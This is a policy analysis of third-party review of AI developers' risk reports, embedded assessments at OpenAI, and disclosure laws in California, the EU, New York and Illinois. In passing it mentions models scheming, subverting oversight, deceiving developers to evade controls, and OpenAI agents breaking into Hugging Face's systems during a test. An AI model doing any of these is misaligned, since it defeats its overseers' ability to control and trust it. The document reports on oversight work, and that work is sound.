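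How well an outside review can make up for material withheld from the public depends on the reviewer's access, independence and freedom to publish. Suppose a company reports that its monitors would catch a model trying to sabotage the company's work, but removes the page of results behind that claim. A reviewer who has read the page can say whether the results support the claim, while one who has seen only the public version can offer little more than an opinion. A reviewer whom the company picked, pays and can drop also has a reason to go easy on it. If the company can cut passages from the review, readers need to know whether the missing text would have changed the verdict. The reviewer can tell them this without revealing the text, but only if the contract allows it.

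### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

In section 3.6 of version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to "work toward" comprehensive, public reviews of its Risk Reports. It calls this an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. A review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. Someone who had read only the public version then couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide whether a report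 is significantly redacted. Anthropic notes that employees who have read the full report can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

Under these conditions, Anthropic could heavily redact its case on biological weapons without having to get an outside review, as long as it had not concluded that a model had crossed the research threshold. The rule is also circular, because a reviewer would be most useful if Anthropic had wrongly decided that its models were below the threshold, and that decision would remove the duty to have a review.

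The trust can make up for this by requesting a review of a Risk Report, a power Anthropic gave it in version 3.2, in April 2026. This power doesn't depend on the two conditions. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly, which gives it some basis for deciding when to request a review. Such a review may cover all or part of the report and may be public or private, but Anthropic doesn't specify who chooses. A private review could improve the company's decisions, but outsiders would learn nothing from it.

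### What the reviewer sees and must assess

Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These individuals also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Section 3.6 leaves open whether Anthropic may pay for the review, but it excludes teams that rely "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and its peers for their income, standing and success. The word "entirely" makes this requirement easy to meet, since a group with one unrelated source of income could arguably pass.

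Anthropic's terms on access are generous, since it may remove text from the reviewer's copy only to obey the law or to protect its legal rights, for example if sharing a passage would endanger its right to treat it as confidential. It states in a footnote that it would not withhold material merely because it was sensitive or might leak. But it may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, so possibly nobody outside the company would read all of it. That could be a problem for an assessment of overall risk, which draws on every part.

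The reviewer must say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, and whether they disagree with any of its key claims. They must also recommend ways to reduce the risks. The reviewer describes the general nature and extent of redactions, says whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are convincing, and judges whether the company has struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest in transparency.

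The reviewer must also say whether any redaction is "material" to their disagreements with the report. This is probably the most useful term for outsiders, because it lets them know whether they can judge a disagreement from the public version. For example, if a reviewer thinks the risk is higher than Anthropic claims and says the reason is in a redacted passage, readers know they cannot rely on the public version.

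Anthropic will ask reviewers to publish their findings. Reviewers must withhold confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review.

The reviewer receives a report within a week after the board and the trust do, and then has 30 days to comment publicly. The comments can therefore arrive 37 days after the board got the report, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust conduct theirs, and that it may later require this. It also usually seeks comments on drafts from trusted outsiders, but has not promised to publish them.

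About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could show that a Risk Report came out on time, but not that its conclusions were right. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

### METR's doubts about the research threshold

METR reviewed one section of the August 2026 Risk Report, on the risks from automated research. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold in July. In its reviews of Anthropic's work on this subject, METR has also read passages the company kept out of the public version.

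Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but this does not prove METR right, because the announcement was based partly on expectations about future models. Still, readers of METR's review had already known for some time that a qualified outsider considered the question open. They could not have learned this from Anthropic's own determination.

The case also shows how little the compulsory rule covers. Anthropic had not yet announced that it met the threshold when it published the August report, so it probably wasn't required to get a review, regardless of METR's view of the models. It is less clear whether the next report, due by February 2027, will require one. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by whether a *model* crosses the threshold, but its November finding was about the company's pace of progress. On a literal reading, it could argue that it still has no highly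 capable model.

Wording elsewhere in the policy counts against that argument. A faster pace of progress is enough to meet the threshold, which Anthropic writes is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. In the same table, Anthropic's plans for developers at this level include Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer, with no mention of redactions as a condition. But according to a footnote, the column listing these plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule in section 3.6 probably prevails.

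METR's position also shows how few candidates there are for this work. A group that specialises in frontier models needs developers to give it access, even if it takes no money from them. METR is now an assessor for OpenAI as well.

### Altman's pledge and the agreements of November

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. As thezvi recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September, promising "employee-like access".

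Apollo Research argued for such access two weeks later in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Outside testers had often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models. For example, a tester who sees only the model cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

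OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI also published protocols for matters such as conflicts of interest, conversations with staff and disputes.

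The four agreements differ greatly. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model and read monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

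| | Scope | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after any redactions OpenAI requests |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | One assessment; a second awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
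| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer study intended for early 2027 | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Continuing collaboration | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research will publish one report on whether training encourages models to subvert control, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Each will set out its methods and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the deal.

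OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms protect an unwelcome conclusion better than the evidence for it. If Apollo found that a model had tried to disable a monitor, the evidence might consist of internal logs, which OpenAI could ask to redact as confidential. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo's word that the evidence exists, though this is much better than relying only on OpenAI's.

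The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo has to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This makes some sense because people misremember, and they may talk more freely if they know Apollo won't publish an offhand remark. But it also means that what an employee says in confidence can become public only if the company confirms it or Apollo already has enough access to prove it.

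OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on the approved list. That would put off most people who wanted to report a problem quietly. Apollo can suggest additions to the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but again not merely because the material is unflattering.

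Apollo's staff do not have the access an employee would ordinarily have. An employee studying the same questions could walk over to a colleague's desk or search the company's Slack messages, but Apollo's staff need permission to do either.

### Transluce and the models nobody else can see

Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, has made the clearest statement that OpenAI fell short of the pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

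Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The public report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee.

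Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The committee will receive the complete findings. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in an internal model, the board could act on that finding, but the public would see only the results about released models.

The study that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027 could reveal more. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, it is intended to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results feed into decisions to release a model. That would give an outsider a much closer view of those decisions. The two organisations have not finalised the details.

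### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company thinks this access lets them find failures it had not anticipated. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covered what mattered most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

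OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement in which the company had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi thought the programme plausibly met that commitment. He noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge, which made the company appear to be backing away from it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack. She said interviews help reviewers find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and had set different terms for each of them. The article also pointed to the earlier inquiry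 into the Hugging Face incident, for which outside researchers had six days on site over three visits. The four months planned for this assessment are a large improvement on that.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the harshest critics. They had been closely involved in METR's work on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. thezvi worried that the dismissals could discourage remaining staff from speaking openly to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

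Transluce's own description confirms that the critics are right about the pledge. Their wider complaint is only partly fair, because assessors can now study training and internal use, which answers one of Apollo's main objections to tests of a finished model. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, considered the collaborations reasonable in themselves. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's policy provides for such a check but does not commit the company to making it public.

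Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the pilot's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, made the complaint, saying OpenAI had restricted the assessment to one part of the training of a single model. A technical employee at OpenAI known as roon replied that this part was the entire training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next. Nightingale thought the access might be too limited for Apollo to reach a definitive finding. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company remained committed to safety.

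The two accounts may partly describe the same arrangement, since one complete run can still provide too little evidence for claims about several models and their internal use. Either way, the public learned of the restriction early because Apollo had kept the right to discuss it. If Apollo's reports don't reach a conclusion on some questions, readers should at least be able to tell whether that is because the science is difficult or because of the limits OpenAI set.

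A reviewer can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments. Without this public record, readers might have taken Apollo's involvement as an endorsement.

### Government testers

Government institutes have an advantage as reviewers because they don't depend on AI companies for their income, but their access can still depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI was among the first developers to sign agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes these agreements as voluntary.

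Companies choose what to publish in their system cards. In its answers for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that both institutes and private groups such as METR and Apollo had tested its models. It reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Because OpenAI decides what is relevant, it could publish a reassuring result and leave out a troubling one without breaking this promise. Anthropic goes a little further by requiring its Risk Reports to include outside parties' evaluation results "as appropriate", which also lets it choose what to include.

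Google has sometimes been reluctant even to name its outside testers, as it was at first with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company tests a model with help from a government institute and then shelves it, there may be no system card, and only the company and the institute will have the findings unless one of them publishes them.

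## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has required large AI developers to publish summaries of their dangerous-capability tests when they release a frontier model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of such models. New York and Illinois have copied much of this law. The European Union's rules give the regulator more information than California's do, but give the public less.

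SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Automated AI research, for which Anthropic,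 OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds, is not on this list. A company could therefore argue that the law does not require it to report results from tests of this ability unless they bear on one of the three listed dangers.

### The report due at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

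The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 set no such deadline. A model card published 22 days after release, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. Calling the model "experimental" or a "preview" would make no difference, because a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

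A release to selected partners can therefore count as deployment. Anthropic gave partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies could argue that those partners were mainly evaluating the models, but that argument is harder to defend if a partner was using a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems.

The law is less clear about enhanced versions such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026 without a system card of its own. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so running the same model for longer on each question does not make it a new one. Such a release could still count as a "substantially modified version", but SB 53 does not define that phrase and requires each large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides. Google gave subscribers the upgraded Gemini 3 Deep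 Think before it published a card for the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was a new or substantially modified frontier model, a transparency report was due when subscribers got access.

SB 53 also requires little detail in the summaries. It sets no length for them and does not require a company to publish its thresholds, its test methods or the reasoning behind its decision. The company must summarise only the assessments it conducted under its own framework, so if the framework did not require a test, there may be no result to report.

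The law's rules on redaction are stricter than the companies' voluntary policies. A developer may remove information only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Anthropic's policy also permits redactions for "other reasons". Under the law, the developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But a company that has to publish only a summary can often leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything.

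### What California learns in confidence

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. This duty applies whether or not the developer releases the model.

In the invented example from the beginning, a company tested a model on 1 March, began using it on 10 March and released it on 1 June. If the company had last reported to California on 1 February, its next summary would be due on 1 May, a month before the public report. If the company never released the model, it would still have to send the state its summary, but it would not have to publish a report.

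The summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature's reason was that the summaries may contain information that could threaten public safety. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, but only about safety incidents. The law also expressly allows the office to pass incident reports on to legislators and the federal government, but it doesn't expressly allow this for the summaries.

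Another gap is that the company has to summarise an assessment only if it has made one, and SB 53 doesn't directly order it to assess each internal model. However, the company's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the company must follow that framework. The state would receive regular reports if the framework requires an assessment before each internal deployment, but might receive very few if the framework is vague.

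The office had not released its official reporting system when the law took effect. It still had not done so by February 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, though its website had contact details for reports.

Developers must separately report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow and covers four kinds. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around its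 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would not clearly have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face during a cyber test, because the list of reportable incidents covers entering another company's systems only if the harm is catastrophic. The fourth heading would have required a report if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring, in a way that revealed a greater danger, unless the test was "designed to elicit" deception. Whether a cyber test fits that description is open to argument.

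### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 lets companies set most of their own safety rules. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state can penalise the company if it does not. Any commitment in the framework is therefore binding, even if the law did not require the company to make it.

Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to testing every frontier model for cyber capabilities before staff use it. If it skips the test, it breaks the law. If it then states in a system card that it followed its framework, it probably breaks the law again, because large developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance. The same rule also forbids any frontier developer from making such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

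The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

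The Attorney General would struggle to show that a company broke a vague promise, such as one to "aim to" publish something or to share results "as appropriate". A company may also weaken its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good or anyone to approve the change. Outsiders could therefore spend up to 30 days judging the company by a version of the framework it has already replaced.

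The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. When Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" in February 2026, it did not know about the gap in its classifiers. It could therefore argue good faith, but a critic could argue that it was unreasonable to rely on the classifiers without checking which conversations they covered.

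That exemption applies only to statements. The text contains no similar exemption for a company that fails to follow its framework, so a lapse that nobody noticed could still be a violation. Whether this lapse was a violation would depend on what Anthropic had promised in the framework it published under SB 53.

The Attorney General also needs evidence, much of which is inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Older California whistleblower law still protects other staff. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

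### Separate compliance frameworks

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, to meet the law's requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy and reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond or differed from the law. OpenAI later made a similar division between its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework.

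There are respectable reasons to keep the voluntary policy separate from the compliance document. Anthropic often revises its voluntary policy, and parts of it, such as the outside review of Risk Reports, are experimental. If breaking any promise in the policy could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would have good reason to remove the ambitious ones. A separate compliance document can also follow the order of the statute, which makes it easier for officials to check.

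The drawback is that the company decides which of its promises the state can enforce. The voluntary policy contains the schedule for Risk Reports, the 30-day rule for internal models and the promise to disclose every redaction. If the compliance framework does not repeat them, Anthropic could miss a deadline without breaking its duty to follow that framework. Readers who know that California makes companies keep their safety promises could easily assume that this applies to the voluntary policy, which is better known.

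Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may not be entirely separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy fits that description. The Attorney General could argue that a company cannot choose which of two such documents counts. Anthropic could answer that the law requires "a" framework covering ten listed subjects, and that it has published one. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could therefore be liable for the claim, even if it was not liable for breaking the policy.

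OpenAI's arrangement is more ambiguous, because the company calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach in the document it wrote for regulators. It could be describing its history or bringing the older promises into the legal framework.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to more models than SB 53 does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

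The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report without delay. In the Model Report, the signatory describes the model, its evaluations, the remaining risks and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security laws require them. A Model Report is much closer to a full Capability Report and Safeguards Report than anything California requires.

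The public is entitled to far less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A required summary must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards.

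A developer can therefore comply fully in Europe while outsiders see very little, and the developer makes the first judgement on whether publication is necessary. However, a company that releases the same model in California and the EU still has to publish the summaries California requires.

The Act also applies mainly to models placed on the market. A company may never need a Model Report for a model it keeps for its own research, although this is less clear if it uses the model to run products it sells in Europe.

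The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

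### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) uses California's definitions of frontier models, large developers and catastrophic risk. Its transparency report requirement, grounds for redaction and ban on misleading statements are also the same as California's.

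Most of the differences favour the state. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Companies send summaries of internal risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The office may share these summaries with other government bodies, but they remain exempt from public records requests.

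The office can also make rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to require fuller test results without a new statute. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The section on transparency reports in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't set a later date, so companies probably have to publish these reports from 2027. They must provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. They have 72 hours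 to report incidents, as in New York. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a vendor's fact sheet, lists the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, and any other material reasonably necessary. The developer can insist that the auditor read this material on the premises and take no notes.

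The auditor must explain any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for its own compliance checks. A compliance audit cannot show that the framework is good, because a company that sets itself easy rules can pass.

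A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in May would add a similar yearly review in the state. The reviewer would also check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements were inconsistent with the reviewer's findings, and would itself publish the summary. From 2029, companies could use only state-accredited reviewers.

California regulates AI auditors but has so far not required audits. Senator Scott Wiener included outside audits in an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and Wiener's later bill, SB 53, omits them. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that they might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, Newsom signed two laws that set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary credential for them. Mondaq's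 *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the work and convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. His order also raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier AI companies.

### Complaints and enforcement

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could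 also act autonomously over long periods, and it believed this model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute was about what a sentence written by OpenAI meant. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading was correct, or at least reasonable, so ambiguous wording gives a company a better defence. The complaint could allege a violation of the law, whereas a year earlier an outsider with the same objection could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word.

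No civil action by California's Attorney General under SB 53 appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether companies are complying, because investigations can stay confidential for a long time and the summaries of internal risk are secret. Politicians have also asked questions outside the law's procedures, as Representative Casar's office did in its letter to Anthropic. Such letters can produce useful answers but do not create a duty to publish.

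### Federal proposals to override state law

The federal government has no equivalent law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty under it for publishing nothing about its tests. But a false claim to be honouring the accord might count under SB 53 as a misleading statement about the management of catastrophic risk.

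Attempts to override state AI laws began before SB 53 was signed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force existed by January 2026, but several of the order's other steps had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

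The more serious proposal came from two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It would also have required large developers to disclose, before releasing a model, the risks they had assessed, the results and their response. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also describes audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A report published 30 days late could have cost a company up to $30 million, whereas California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

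The two later split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent review. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December.

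On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that switched the bill to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. Which state laws survived would depend largely on how Congress or the courts compared them with the federal law. Illinois requires one audit a year and the June draft required two, but a state could have weaker audit rules and stronger publication rules.

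*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December debate on federal preemption. Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA wanted one standard that companies could follow in every state, and warned that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That concern is weaker for frontier reporting, since the three state laws are nearly identical and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, thought Congress should match the strongest state protections.

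*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. This makes a broad federal override of state laws less likely. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. The state laws remain in place until Congress acts, though SB 53 does not apply where valid federal law overrides it.

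| Law | What must be public | What goes only to an authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | The framework; material changes to it within 30 days; a report by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
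| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The full Model Report by market release, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
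| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2027 | A report by the day of release; from 2028, also the framework and a redacted audit report | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | None |
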